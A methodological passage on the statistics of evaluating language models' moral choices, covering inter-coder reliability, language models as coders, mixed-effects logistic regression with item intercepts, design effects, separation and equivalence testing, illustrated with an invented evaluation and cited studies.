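Some features partly measure moral judgment. In the Iranian ratings, emotional aversion averaged 4.36 for the categories of immoral acts and 2.96 for the moral ones, while emotional intensity did not differ significantly. The aversion ratings may therefore partly reflect disapproval. Words such as "betrayal", "exploitation" and "abuse" have the same problem, because coders have to decide whether an act was wrong before they can apply them. It is safer to ask whether the agent broke an agreement or how much money the victim lost. Chen instructs the model to "Rate the stakes, not the blame",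 and to rate the whole situation without considering who is at fault.

### Agreement between coders

Coders who work without seeing the model's answers can still make mistakes. The usual check is to have several of them rate the same items independently and see how often they agree. Raw agreement, the share of items to which two coders give the same code, is too generous because they would sometimes agree by guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

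κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two coders would agree if each kept their own proportions of yes and no answers but assigned those answers at random. Suppose the two coders agree about promise-breaking in 90% of the 120 invented items. If both say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If both say yes to 10% of the items, chance agreement is 82%, mostly because both say no, and kappa falls to 0.44.

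Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more coders. Observed agreement is the share of coder pairs that chose the same code, averaged over the items, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the coders as a group use each code.

Shafiei and colleagues had three annotators, whose agreement depended heavily on the question. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for which option was better for the person described in the dilemma, and 0.71 for whether the wording described this person positively, negatively or neutrally. For which option to follow, kappa was only 0.32 before the annotators read the consequences and 0.36 afterwards. The pairwise agreement implies that all three agreed on which option was better for the person in 94 of the 100 dilemmas, but agreed on which option to follow in only 49 before reading the consequences and 52 afterwards.

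Raters who disagree about who benefits have probably misread the dilemma or the instructions, but raters who disagree about what to do may have understood both and have different moral views. Averaging their answers about what to do would not bring the evaluator closer to a correct rating, which is another reason to keep verdicts off the list.

Kappa in its basic form is less suitable for graded scales, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 7. For these, researchers use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which measures *reliability*: the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. One common version is

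ICC = item variance / (item variance + coder variance + error variance)

Coder variance arises when some coders give higher scores than others on all items. Error variance is the remaining disagreement about particular items. If the item variance is 1.0, the coder variance 0.2 and the error variance 0.8, the ICC is 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5. When the same coders rate every item, a coder who scores high raises all the averages equally and cannot affect the regression coefficients. The evaluator can then leave out the coder variance, which gives an ICC of 1.0 / 1.8, or 0.56.

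Reliability also depends on the items. Coders may easily tell a white lie from a fraud but struggle to rank ten frauds, so the same coders will have a lower ICC on a set that contains only frauds. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a reliability figure from one set of items holds for another.

#### Averaging several coders

Half of the variance in a rating with a reliability of 0.5 is noise, but averaging several coders reduces it. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k coders from the reliability r of a single one:

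reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three coders and a single-coder reliability of 0.5, this gives 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Averaging the ratings leaves the item variance unchanged and cuts the noise variance to a third. If both variances start at 1, the reliability rises from 1 / 2 to 1 / (1 + 1/3). Each further coder helps less. Five coders would reach 0.83, and nine would reach 0.90.

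Evaluators who subtract one option's score from the other's should calculate the reliability of the difference, which is usually lower than that of the separate scores. Suppose each option's harm ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.4 because some items are serious whatever the agent does. If the two sets vary equally and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.67. It is lower because subtraction removes some of the real differences between items but leaves the errors in both ratings.

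The Spearman-Brown formula works only if the coders make independent errors. If all three coders misunderstand the instructions in the same way, averaging will not remove the mistake, and their high agreement will hide it.

### Language models as coders

A language model can rate thousands of options in an afternoon, and running it several times costs little. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of their 135 dilemmas. The model saw only the original post, not the Reddit votes or the participants' responses. The researchers averaged the three severity ratings and took the majority answer on who was affected and whether any of those people were vulnerable.

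This blinding has limits. The prompt told the model that the research was about how the seriousness of a situation relates to readers' responses, and ideally a coder, whether human or model, would not know that. The posts were also public and dated from 2020 or earlier, so the model may have been trained on some of them and on the comments that judged them. Evaluators who use published dilemmas should expect the same problem.

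The ratings from the three runs agreed almost perfectly. The ICC for severity was 0.96, and the severity ratings were identical for 98 dilemmas and within one point of each other for the rest. The answers on whether anyone vulnerable was affected were the same in all three runs for 126 dilemmas.

To check the model's codes, the researchers asked three people per task to code a random sample of 50 posts, then compared the model's codes with the majority vote. For severity, the annotators compared pairs of posts, so this check covers the order of the ratings but not the exact numbers. The comparison used three measures: *precision*, the share of the model's positive codes that people agreed with; *recall*, the share of people's positive codes that the model also gave; and *F1*, which combines the two into one score.

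| Task | Model's precision | Model's recall | Model's F1 | Average person's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Any vulnerable person | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| A child | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Which of two posts is more severe | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The comparison slightly favours the human annotators, because each of them contributed to the majority vote used to score them. The model still did about as well as a person at identifying who was affected, and nearly as well at rating severity. It did worse on vulnerability, where it found every post that the majority had marked, but the human annotators rejected 44% of the posts it marked. In the full set, the model coded 46% of the dilemmas as affecting someone vulnerable. If its error rate was the same in the full set, the true share was about 26%.

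One of the three annotators made the same kind of error, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.00. The definition of a vulnerable person may therefore have been too loose, and a stricter one might have helped both the human and the model. Repeated runs of the model could not have revealed this problem, because they gave the same answer on nearly every dilemma.

#### Errors that repeated runs share

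Agreement between runs measures only how consistent a model is. Suppose the real differences in harm between items have a variance of 1.0. Suppose also that the model misjudges particular items in the same way every time, which adds a variance of 0.6, and that random variation between runs adds 0.07. The ICC between runs is then 1.6 / 1.67, or 0.96, because it counts the repeated mistakes as real differences between items. The true reliability of a single run is 1.0 / 1.67, or 0.60. Averaging three runs raises it only to 0.62, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.625.

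Camuffo and colleagues recommend varying the prompt and the model as well as repeating the runs. In their demonstrations, changing the construct's wording, the context, the prompt or the model shifted the codes by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their examples come from business research, so the range may differ for moral features. They also warn that when coding takes little effort, it is easy to keep trying prompts until the results look right. An evaluator can avoid this by settling on the prompts before running the regression.

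Using several models helps only where their mistakes differ. Over and Greenberg used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from different companies, and averaged the two scores when they were close. A person decided only when the scores were further apart. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but if both misjudge a scenario in the same way, nobody reviews it. People should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

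#### Coders related to the model under evaluation

The coder's errors are most damaging when the model under evaluation makes the same ones. If the coder is a model from the same company, the two may have learned from similar data and feedback, so the coder may rate as severe whatever the evaluated model tends to avoid. Hiding the evaluated model's answers from the coder does not prevent this, because the coder would give the same ratings without seeing them.

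Suppose in the invented evaluation, deception has a true coefficient of 0.5 and harm has no effect. The models also tend to avoid some options for an unrated reason, such as a mention of medication. This tendency is unrelated to deception or harm, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it adds 0.5 to the logit of rejection. A coder unrelated to the models rates harm correctly, and the regression gives roughly the right coefficients. A related coder shares the tendency, so the same increase raises its harm ratings by half a standard deviation.

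In a linear approximation, the coefficient on deception falls from 0.5 to 0.27, while harm gets a coefficient of 0.37 even though it has no effect on the models' choices. The harm ratings now partly reflect what the models avoid, so they predict the choices. Because harm is correlated with deception, the regression also attributes some of deception's effect to harm. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that harm influences the choices more than deception does.

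A related coder can be the better choice if the evaluator wants to know how the model sees the items, since a model can respond only to the harm it recognises, and a similar model is likely to recognise the same harm. But the ratings are then not an independent measure of how harmful the options are, and they cannot separate a response to harm from any other aversion that the two models share.

The simplest precaution is to choose coders from outside the families of the six models under evaluation. Models from different companies may still share a lot of training text, so the evaluator should also have people rate a random sample of items. The evaluator can then check whether the model coder's errors, measured as its rating minus the average human rating, are larger for the options that the evaluated models reject. It also helps to fit the regression separately with each coder's ratings.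 If the coefficient on deception is 0.5 with one coder and 0.27 with another, the evaluator needs to find out which ratings are wrong before drawing a conclusion about the models.

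## Fitting a mixed-effects model to the choices

After coders have rated the items and the models have answered them, the evaluator can estimate how much weight each feature carries in the models' choices. The 7,200 responses in the invented evaluation come from only 120 dilemmas, so the regression needs the random effects mentioned earlier. A mixed-effects regression combines random effects with ordinary coefficients.

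### The equation

The equation for the invented evaluation is the one given earlier with two terms added at the end:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b₁ × deception + b₂ × harm + b₃ × illegality + b₄ × promise-breaking + b₅ × number affected + item intercept + model effect

In this equation, p is the probability that a particular model rejects option A on a particular item, and the constant is the logit for an item with average ratings. The *model effect* raises or lowers the logit for all of one model's answers, so it is positive for a model that rejects option A unusually often.

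The *item intercept* raises or lowers the logit for all the answers to one item. It covers anything else about the dilemma that affects the models' answers, such as its wording or a feature that nobody rated. The regression treats the intercepts as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's standard deviation, which is 1.25 logits in the invented evaluation. Suppose the ratings of the boiler dilemma predict a logit of 0.5, which is a rejection rate of 62%. An intercept of 1.25 would raise the rate to 85%, and an intercept of −1.25 would lower it to 32%. About two-thirds of items have intercepts between these two values, so dilemmas with identical ratings can get very different answers.

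The feature coefficients would be impossible to estimate if each item had its own unrestricted constant. An item has the same deception rating in all 60 of its answers, so 120 free constants could reproduce every item's rejection rate without using the ratings. The bell curve restricts the intercepts enough for the features to explain some of the variation between items. Using it also means assuming that the intercepts are unrelated to the rated features, so an item intercept does not correct for a rival feature that was left out of the ratings.

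In the statistical language R, the lme4 package fits the equation with one line:

`glmer(reject ~ deception + harm + illegality + promise + number + model + (1 | item), family = binomial)`

The term `(1 | item)` adds the item intercepts.

### Items as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common practice in language research that he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would compare two kinds of words and test whether the difference would hold for new participants, but not whether it would hold for new words, so a few unusual words in the experiment might have produced the difference.

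Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same problem in their field, where participants might respond to photographs of a few Black and white people who represent whole groups. They showed that ignoring the variation among either participants or stimuli produces substantial bias. Their solution was a mixed-effects regression with *crossed* random effects, one set for participants and one for stimuli. In an evaluation, the models correspond to the participants and the dilemmas to the stimuli.

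If researchers ignore the variation among stimuli, their results extend to new participants only when those participants see exactly the same stimuli, as Wolsiefer points out in work on measures of implicit attitudes. An evaluator who reports that models avoid deception is making a claim about deceptive options in general, so the analysis must allow for the possibility that another 120 dilemmas would have given a different answer. Although the dilemmas are not a random sample, treating them as one supports a conclusion about other dilemmas that the same writers might have written in the same way. A set made up entirely of workplace lies would still provide little evidence about lies within families.

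### Why more answers cannot replace more items

The *intraclass correlation* introduced earlier for coders can also describe how similar the answers to one item are. For a logistic regression, a common version is

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + 3.29)

The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the logistic distribution, and it represents the randomness of individual answers. An item standard deviation of 1.25 gives a variance of 1.56, so the correlation is 1.56 / 4.85, or 0.32. The *design effect* then gives the factor by which this correlation reduces the information in the responses about a feature of the items:

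design effect = 1 + (answers per item − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 60 answers per item, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.32, or about 20. The 7,200 responses therefore carry about as much information on deception as 360 independent ones.

| Items | Answers per item | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 308 |
| 120 | 60 | 7,200 | 360 |
| 120 | 600 | 72,000 | 371 |
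| 240 | 30 | 7,200 | 696 |
| 480 | 15 | 7,200 | 1,307 |

Collecting ten times as many answers adds the equivalent of 11 responses. Spreading the original 7,200 answers over twice as many items nearly doubles the information without requiring more answers, though someone has to write and rate the new items.

Like the extra participants in Sweetman and McManus's calculation, extra answers only make the estimate for each item more precise. For an item that the models reject half the time, the logit estimated from 60 answers has a sampling variance of about 0.07. The intercepts add a variance of 1.56 however many answers there are. Increasing the answers per item from 60 to 600 therefore lowers the total variance only from 1.63 to 1.57. This reduces the standard error of a feature's coefficient by about 2%, compared with 68% if all the answers were independent.

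An ordinary logistic regression on the 7,200 responses would report standard errors too small by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A feature with no effect would then pass the usual 5% significance test more than 60% of the time. This is consistent with Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where tests that allowed for only one of the two sources of variation could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases.

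The figure of 360 is an approximation. Mandujano Reyes (2026) warns in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a share of variance on the logit scale is larger than the intraclass correlation of the yes/no answers themselves. If the average rejection rate is 50%, an item standard deviation of 1.25 logits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between the yes/no answers. The equivalent number of responses would then be about 480, and ten times as many answers would raise it only to about 510, so extra answers still add very little.

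The calculation also assumes that two answers from the same model are no more alike than answers from two different models. In practice they are often much more alike. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" answers in a conversation affects a model's next judgment. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each model judged each item ten times with no conversation history, at a temperature of 1. In about 88% of the cases Temkit could classify by consistency, the model gave the same answer every time. If all six models in the invented evaluation always repeated their answers in this way, the 7,200 responses would contain only 720 distinct ones. With a correlation of 0.32 between models, these would be worth about 276 independent responses.

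The evaluator can allow for this by adding an intercept for each combination of item and model, written `(1 | item:model)` in R. This intercept represents a tendency in one model's choices on a particular dilemma that the other models may not have.

Temkit applied the design effect to real data, using 8,387 observations of how far conversation history had changed a model's rate of answering "no" or "yes" to an item. Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and models for 2.6%. Because each item contributed about 133 observations, even this small item share made the data equivalent to about 870 independent observations. An evaluator who analyses choices directly should expect a larger item share, since Temkit's measure subtracts the model's normal answer rate for each item, which removes most of the stable differences between items. Temkit also used a linear regression, so the 6.6% isn't directly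 comparable with the 0.32 above.

### One model sampled repeatedly

With a single model, a simpler analysis gives nearly the same answer. The evaluator calculates the share of each item's ten answers that reject option A, then runs an ordinary linear regression of these 120 proportions on the features. Each item contributes one row, so the standard errors reflect the number of items even without random effects.

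*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends averaging repeated answers as the first choice when they differ only by noise. Averaging is mathematically equivalent to a linear mixed-effects regression when every group has the same number of answers. For yes/no choices, the two methods are only approximately equivalent because they use different scales.

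To stay on the logit scale, the evaluator can convert each count into an *empirical logit*, which adds half an answer to each side so that the odds are never zero or infinite:

empirical logit = log((rejections + 0.5) / (acceptances + 0.5))

Seven rejections out of ten give log(7.5 / 3.5), or 0.76, and ten out of ten give log(10.5 / 0.5), or 3.04. This transformation works well when most items get a mixture of answers. If most items get unanimous answers, plain proportions are easier to defend, because the value for a unanimous item depends heavily on the 0.5 added to each count.

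Coefficients from models with and without item intercepts are also on different scales, so comparing them directly can be misleading. Suppose the mixed-effects coefficient on deception is 0.5. For an item that the model would otherwise reject 50% of the time, one more standard deviation of deception raises the rejection rate to 62%. The same change in logits has less effect on items whose intercepts already put the rate close to 0% or 100%, so the average rate across all items rises from 50% to only about 60%. A logistic regression without item intercepts estimates this average relationship, so its coefficient would be about 0.4. Both coefficients are correct, but the mixed-effects one describes a change within a typical item, while the other describes a change in the average across items.

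### Several models

The evaluator must also decide whether to treat the models as *fixed effects* or *random effects*. With fixed effects, each model gets its own estimate, and the conclusions cover only the models tested. With random effects, the models are treated as a sample from a larger population, and the regression estimates how much that population varies. The invented evaluation should use fixed effects, because its six models are too few to estimate this variation well. Lin suggests having at least about 20 models, and treating results from fewer than five as descriptions of the models tested. Even 20 models may not represent the population well if most of them come from a few companies.

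A model effect lets one model reject option A more often than another overall, but deception still has the same coefficient for every model. If the coefficient were really 1 for three models and 0 for three others, the estimate would be about 0.5, which describes none of them. The evaluator can avoid this by letting the coefficient differ between models. With fixed effects, the evaluator multiplies the feature by an indicator for each model. With many models, the evaluator can instead add a *random slope*, which assumes that the models' coefficients follow a bell curve around an average.

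The size of an effect can differ greatly between models. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of six language models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. In dilemmas where the harm was direct, discussion made the models more accepting of harming one person for the greater good. The coefficient for discussion was positive for every model but ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

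If the coefficient on deception can differ between models, the coefficients on the main competing explanations should be able to differ too. Otherwise, a model that responds strongly to harm may appear to respond strongly to deception, because the regression can only represent the difference through the deception coefficient. In the invented evaluation, letting all five coefficients differ gives 30 coefficients, which is manageable with 120 items and much like running a separate regression for each model.

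Comparing those coefficients across six models involves 15 pairs, and some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes compared the accuracy of six models on 1,497 questions from a knowledge test and found that 5 of the 15 differences were significant at the 5% level. Only 3 remained significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Choosing the random effects

The right random effects depend on what the evaluator is estimating. Mandujano Reyes fitted a regression with an intercept for each of the test's 14 subjects, and the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding an intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from comparing the models question by question.

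Item intercepts make comparisons between models more precise and estimates for item features, such as deception, less precise. All six models answer the same items, so a hard item lowers all their scores, and its difficulty cancels out when the regression compares one model with another. Without item intercepts, the regression treats that shared difficulty as noise. Difficulty does not cancel out when the regression compares honest items with deceptive ones, because these are different groups of items. In both cases, the standard error is more accurate with item intercepts.

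If an evaluator uses several variations of each scenario, as Sauter and Schirmer did, the regression needs an intercept for each scenario as well as one for each variation. Otherwise, it will treat three variations of one scenario as three unrelated scenarios.

Keshmirian and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare three sets of random effects for their main analysis. The AIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter, so a lower score is better.

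| Random effects | AIC |
|---|---|
| An intercept for each dilemma | 38,759 |
| The same, plus a slope for repetition number within each dilemma | 38,653 |
| An intercept for each dilemma and one for each repetition number | 38,761 |

They chose the version with slopes, which lets each dilemma's ratings drift up or down across repetitions. It fits much better, although it is unclear why the repetition number should matter if the runs were independent. They also report that adding repetition intercepts did not improve on the version with slopes, with a test statistic of 0.00. The AIC scores imply that this test compared repetition intercepts with the simplest version, because an extra parameter that doesn't improve the fit raises the AIC by exactly 2. This mistake doesn't affect the choice between the three versions.

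The more serious limitation is that all three versions assume discussion has the same effect on every dilemma. The coefficient for discussion was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.046. But when the researchers separated the dilemmas by type, the coefficient was 0.59 for personal dilemmas, and there was no significant change for impersonal ones. The effect evidently varies, and a regression that ignores this is likely to understate the uncertainty about new dilemmas. A random slope for discussion within each dilemma would have addressed the problem, and the data could support one because the models judged the dilemmas both alone and in groups.

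An evaluator needs the same kind of slope for any condition that changes within an item, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Deception cannot have one because each item has only one deception rating, so the deception coefficient can vary between models but not between items.

Random effects also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with a small set of items. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation. Their pilot used 20 items. One analysis used 1,680 responses to measure how much more this framing increased refusals in an instruction-tuned model than in its base model.

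They estimated this difference in two ways. An ordinary logistic regression with *cluster-robust* standard errors, which base the uncertainty on how much the results vary between items, gave a coefficient of 0.48, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.96. An approximate Bayesian regression with item intercepts gave 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.94. The result therefore looks borderline in the first regression but clear in the second.

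A somewhat larger coefficient is normal with item intercepts, but the narrower interval is suspect. Burnat and Davidson attribute the narrowness partly to the extra assumptions about how items vary and partly to an approximation that understates the probability of extreme values. It is also likely because their Bayesian regression let the baseline refusal rate vary between items, but not the effect of the framing. They based their main tests on item-level comparisons and kept both regressions as checks, which seems right for 20 items. Cluster-robust errors can also be too small with so few items, so even the wider interval may be too narrow.

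Software can also drop a random effect without making it obvious. When Mandujano Reyes simulated yes/no data with weak clustering, the regression sometimes estimated the variance of the random effects as exactly zero. Statisticians call this a *singular fit*, and it reduces the analysis to an ordinary regression. An evaluator should report the estimated item standard deviation so that readers can see whether the random intercepts had any effect. Lin advises including random slopes where the design calls for them and removing them only if the software cannot fit the regression.

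### Answer order, refusals and ratings

Some models favour whichever option comes first. Lin cites a finding that changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" can also alter a model's moral judgments. The evaluator should put option A first in half of the answers and add a term for order to the equation, scored as 0.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The constant then describes the average of the two orders. The order term should be allowed to vary between models, since the effect of order does.

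Even when the order of the options is balanced, a model that always picks the first one will reject option A in five answers out of ten, just like a model that finds the dilemma difficult. Comparing the answers from each order distinguishes the two cases.

Refusals are harder to handle because a model may decline to choose most often in the items that matter most. Suppose a model is given a dilemma about a serious fraud ten times. It refuses to choose six times, rejects the deceptive option twice and accepts it twice. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the rejection rate is 50%. If refusals count as rejections, it is 80%. Counting them as rejections makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether the model would carry out the deception, but not which option it prefers. A separate regression with refusal as the outcome can show whether refusals depend on deception or harm.

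It also helps to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Temkit could not extract a clear yes or no from 7.09% of responses. The overall effect of conversation history was −0.17 standard deviations. Filling in every missing answer to weaken the effect brought it to −0.03, and filling them in to strengthen it brought it to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide for such a small share of missing answers.

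If the models rate an option on a scale instead of choosing, the evaluator can use an ordinal regression like the one that Sweetman and McManus used for wrongness ratings. On a seven-point scale, the equation has six thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings:

log(probability of k or lower / probability of more than k) = threshold k − (features + item intercept + model effect)

A positive coefficient means higher ratings are more likely. In the study by Keshmirian and colleagues, the coefficient for discussion is 0.31, so discussion multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.36. In the equation, this factor is the same at every point on the scale, so the model would fit badly if discussion turned 1s into 2s but never turned 5s into 6s.

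### Models that always give the same answer

Temkit's results suggest that many models give the same answer to a dilemma every time. Repeated sampling then adds almost no information, and the evaluator can use each model's majority answer to each item. But a logistic regression may fail on such data.

Suppose a single model gives one answer to each of the 120 items. In this version of the example, coders have marked promise-breaking only as present or absent, and 12 items have a broken promise. The model rejects option A in all 12 of those items and in 54 of the other 108. The odds of rejection are therefore 12 to 0 with a broken promise and 54 to 54 without one. The coefficient on promise-breaking is the logarithm of the ratio of these odds, so it should be infinite.

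Ordinary logistic regression fits the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. The probability of 12 rejections in a row is 56% with a coefficient of 3, 92% with a coefficient of 5 and 99.9% with a coefficient of 10. A larger coefficient always fits slightly better, so there is no best value. Statisticians call this *separation*, because the feature perfectly separates some or all of the rejected items from the accepted ones. It can also happen when a combination of graded features predicts every answer.

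The software usually stops at an arbitrary large coefficient and reports an enormous standard error. A standard significance test then finds no significant effect of promise-breaking, even though the model never accepted a broken promise. Item intercepts do not solve this. If most items are unanimous, the regression may also estimate a huge item standard deviation, which makes the other coefficients larger and less stable.

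Burnat and Davidson had a related problem because harmful responses were rare. Their instruction-tuned model gave 48 in 840 attempts, 29 of them on a single item. To check the result, they drew 1,000 new sets of 20 items from the original 20, with repeats allowed, and fitted the regression to each. The regression failed in 26 sets because the outcome varied too little. In some others, the standard errors were so unstable that the p-value for the difference between the base and tuned models rose from 0.025 to 0.18. The direction of the difference was the same in 99.5% of the sets, so the instability affected the significance test much more than the estimated difference.

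The statistician David Firth proposed a remedy in 1993, originally to reduce the bias of estimates from small samples. Instead of maximising only the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the coefficients make the data, his method maximises

log-likelihood + ½ × log(determinant of the information matrix)

The information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. When a coefficient becomes so large that the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, this information shrinks towards zero and the added term becomes strongly negative. This penalty eventually outweighs the small gain in fit, so the estimate stays finite.

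With a single yes/no feature, the method is equivalent to adding half an answer to each cell of the table. The odds for items with a broken promise become 12.5 / 0.5, or 25, and the odds for the others remain 1. The coefficient is the logarithm of 25, which is 3.2. This shortcut doesn't work with more features, but software can still find the maximum. At least one study of vision-language models has used the method.

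Firth's penalty does not account for repeated answers, and the usual software for it has no item intercepts, so it suits an analysis of one model with one row per item. For several models, the evaluator can use a Bayesian mixed-effects regression with a prior that treats very large coefficients as unlikely, which also keeps the estimates finite. With either method, the estimate depends partly on the penalty or the prior, because a coefficient of 3 fits 12 unanimous items almost as well as a coefficient of 10.

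## Testing the intended feature against its rivals

To find out whether harm explains why the models reject deceptive options, the evaluator fits three regressions to the same choices. One has only deception as a feature, one has only harm, and one has both. The item intercepts and model effects stay in all three. Leaving aside illegality, promise-breaking and the number affected for now, the invented evaluation gives these coefficients, with 95% intervals in brackets:

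| Features in the regression | Deception | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception only | 0.80 | |
| Harm only | | 1.07 |
| Deception and harm | 0.10 (−0.30 to 0.50) | 1.00 (0.60 to 1.40) |

Increasing deception by one standard deviation raises a 50% rejection rate to 69% when deception is the only predictor in the regression, but only to about 52% when harm is also included.

The missing 0.70 comes from harm. Because the two features have a correlation of 0.7, an option that is one standard deviation more deceptive is on average 0.7 standard deviations more harmful. When harm is not in the equation, the coefficient on deception includes the effect of this extra harm:

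deception alone = deception with harm equal + correlation × harm with deception equal

0.80 = 0.10 + 0.7 × 1.00

This holds exactly in a linear regression with standardised features and approximately in a logistic one. A rival can distort the result only if it is correlated with the intended feature and predicts the choices. If harm had a correlation of 0.1 with deception, it would add only 0.10 to the coefficient. But four rivals that each add 0.15 would inflate the coefficient by 0.60, so the evaluator should also fit a regression that includes all the rivals at once.

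### What each outcome means

In the table below, a feature "survives" if its 95% interval excludes zero when the other feature is in the equation.

| Result with both features | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Only deception survives | Harm, as the coders rated it, does not fully explain the rejections. Another rival still might, and so might errors in the harm ratings. |
| Only harm survives | The deception-only result is not good evidence that the models respond to deception. They may still respond to it somewhat. |
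| Both survive | Each feature helps to predict the choices at a given level of the other. The evaluator should report both sizes. |
| Neither survives | If each feature predicts the choices alone, the items cannot separate them. If neither does, there is no clear evidence for either. |
| Deception changes sign | Among equally harmful options, the models reject the more deceptive ones less often. The evaluator should look for an unrated feature that could explain this. |

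Leaving harm out of the equation can change the sign of the coefficient on deception. If the coefficient were −0.20 with harm included, omitting harm would add 0.70 and bring it to 0.50. The coefficient might be negative with harm included because many of the most deceptive harmless options are kind, like the lie about the surprise party, and the models accept them.

A rival can also hide an effect. If the rival's coefficient were −0.70, deception alone would appear to have no effect. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses an example in which half of the patients die whether or not they are treated, and a link between treatment and death appears only once the analyst accounts for sex. The evaluator should therefore fit the regression with both features even if deception alone doesn't predict the model's choices.

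Showing that harm matters more than deception requires a test of the difference between their coefficients. The two coefficients can be nearly equal even when harm's interval excludes zero and deception's includes it. In the example, the difference is 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 1.64. Harm does appear to have the larger coefficient, but the gap could be small or very large.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

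The interval for deception includes zero, but it also includes 0.50, which would raise a 50% rejection rate to 62%, so the evaluator cannot conclude that deception makes no difference. Researchers often make this mistake. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

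An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The evaluator first chooses the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose this is 0.20 logits in either direction, enough to move a 50% rejection rate to 55% or 45%. The evaluator then tests whether the coefficient is significantly above −0.20 and significantly below 0.20, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the coefficient's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

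Lakens gives an example from moral psychology, in which a study found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In a replication, the control group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and the organic food group averaged 5.22. The replicators set the bounds at 0.384 points, the difference the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. Both one-sided tests were significant, so they could reject any effect larger than 0.384 points.

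The invented evaluation fails its test because the 90% interval for deception, about −0.24 to 0.44, extends past both bounds. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, call such a result inconclusive. They also recommend testing whether an effect is large enough to matter, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie beyond a bound. Harm passes this second test because its interval starts at 0.60. If deception had no effect, the evaluator would need about 1,070 items for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 0.20.

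With bounds of 0.50, deception would have passed. The evaluator must therefore choose the bounds before seeing the results, though it is often unclear how to choose them. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used 0.10 for its standardised coefficients because the researchers found no clear basis for another figure. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have a good chance of detecting, but this gives smaller studies wider bounds. With 120 items, the bound would be about 0.60, which would let the evaluator dismiss a change from 50% to 64%. It is better to ask how large a change in the rejection rate would alter a decision about using the model.

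### Why logistic coefficients change without confounding

Adding a feature to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a different set has equal numbers of items in each cell of this table, which shows how often a model rejects option A:

| | Low deception | High deception |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm | 10% | 50% |
| High harm | 50% | 90% |

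Harm cannot confound deception here, because harm is equally common at both levels of deception. More deception raises the rejection rate by 40 percentage points whether harm is low or high. Averaged over harm, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, which is also 40 points. But the logit coefficient on deception is 2.20 with harm in the equation and 1.69 without it. The coefficient is smaller without harm because the averaged rates are closer to 50%, where the same change in percentage points is a smaller change in logits.

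Statisticians call this property *noncollapsibility*. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) describe a randomised treatment that multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every patient. When they average over a strong predictor of the outcome, the odds ratio is only about 1.6, although nothing confounds the comparison. Both figures are correct, because the larger one compares similar patients and the smaller one compares whole groups. The coefficients from regressions with and without item intercepts are both correct for the same reason.

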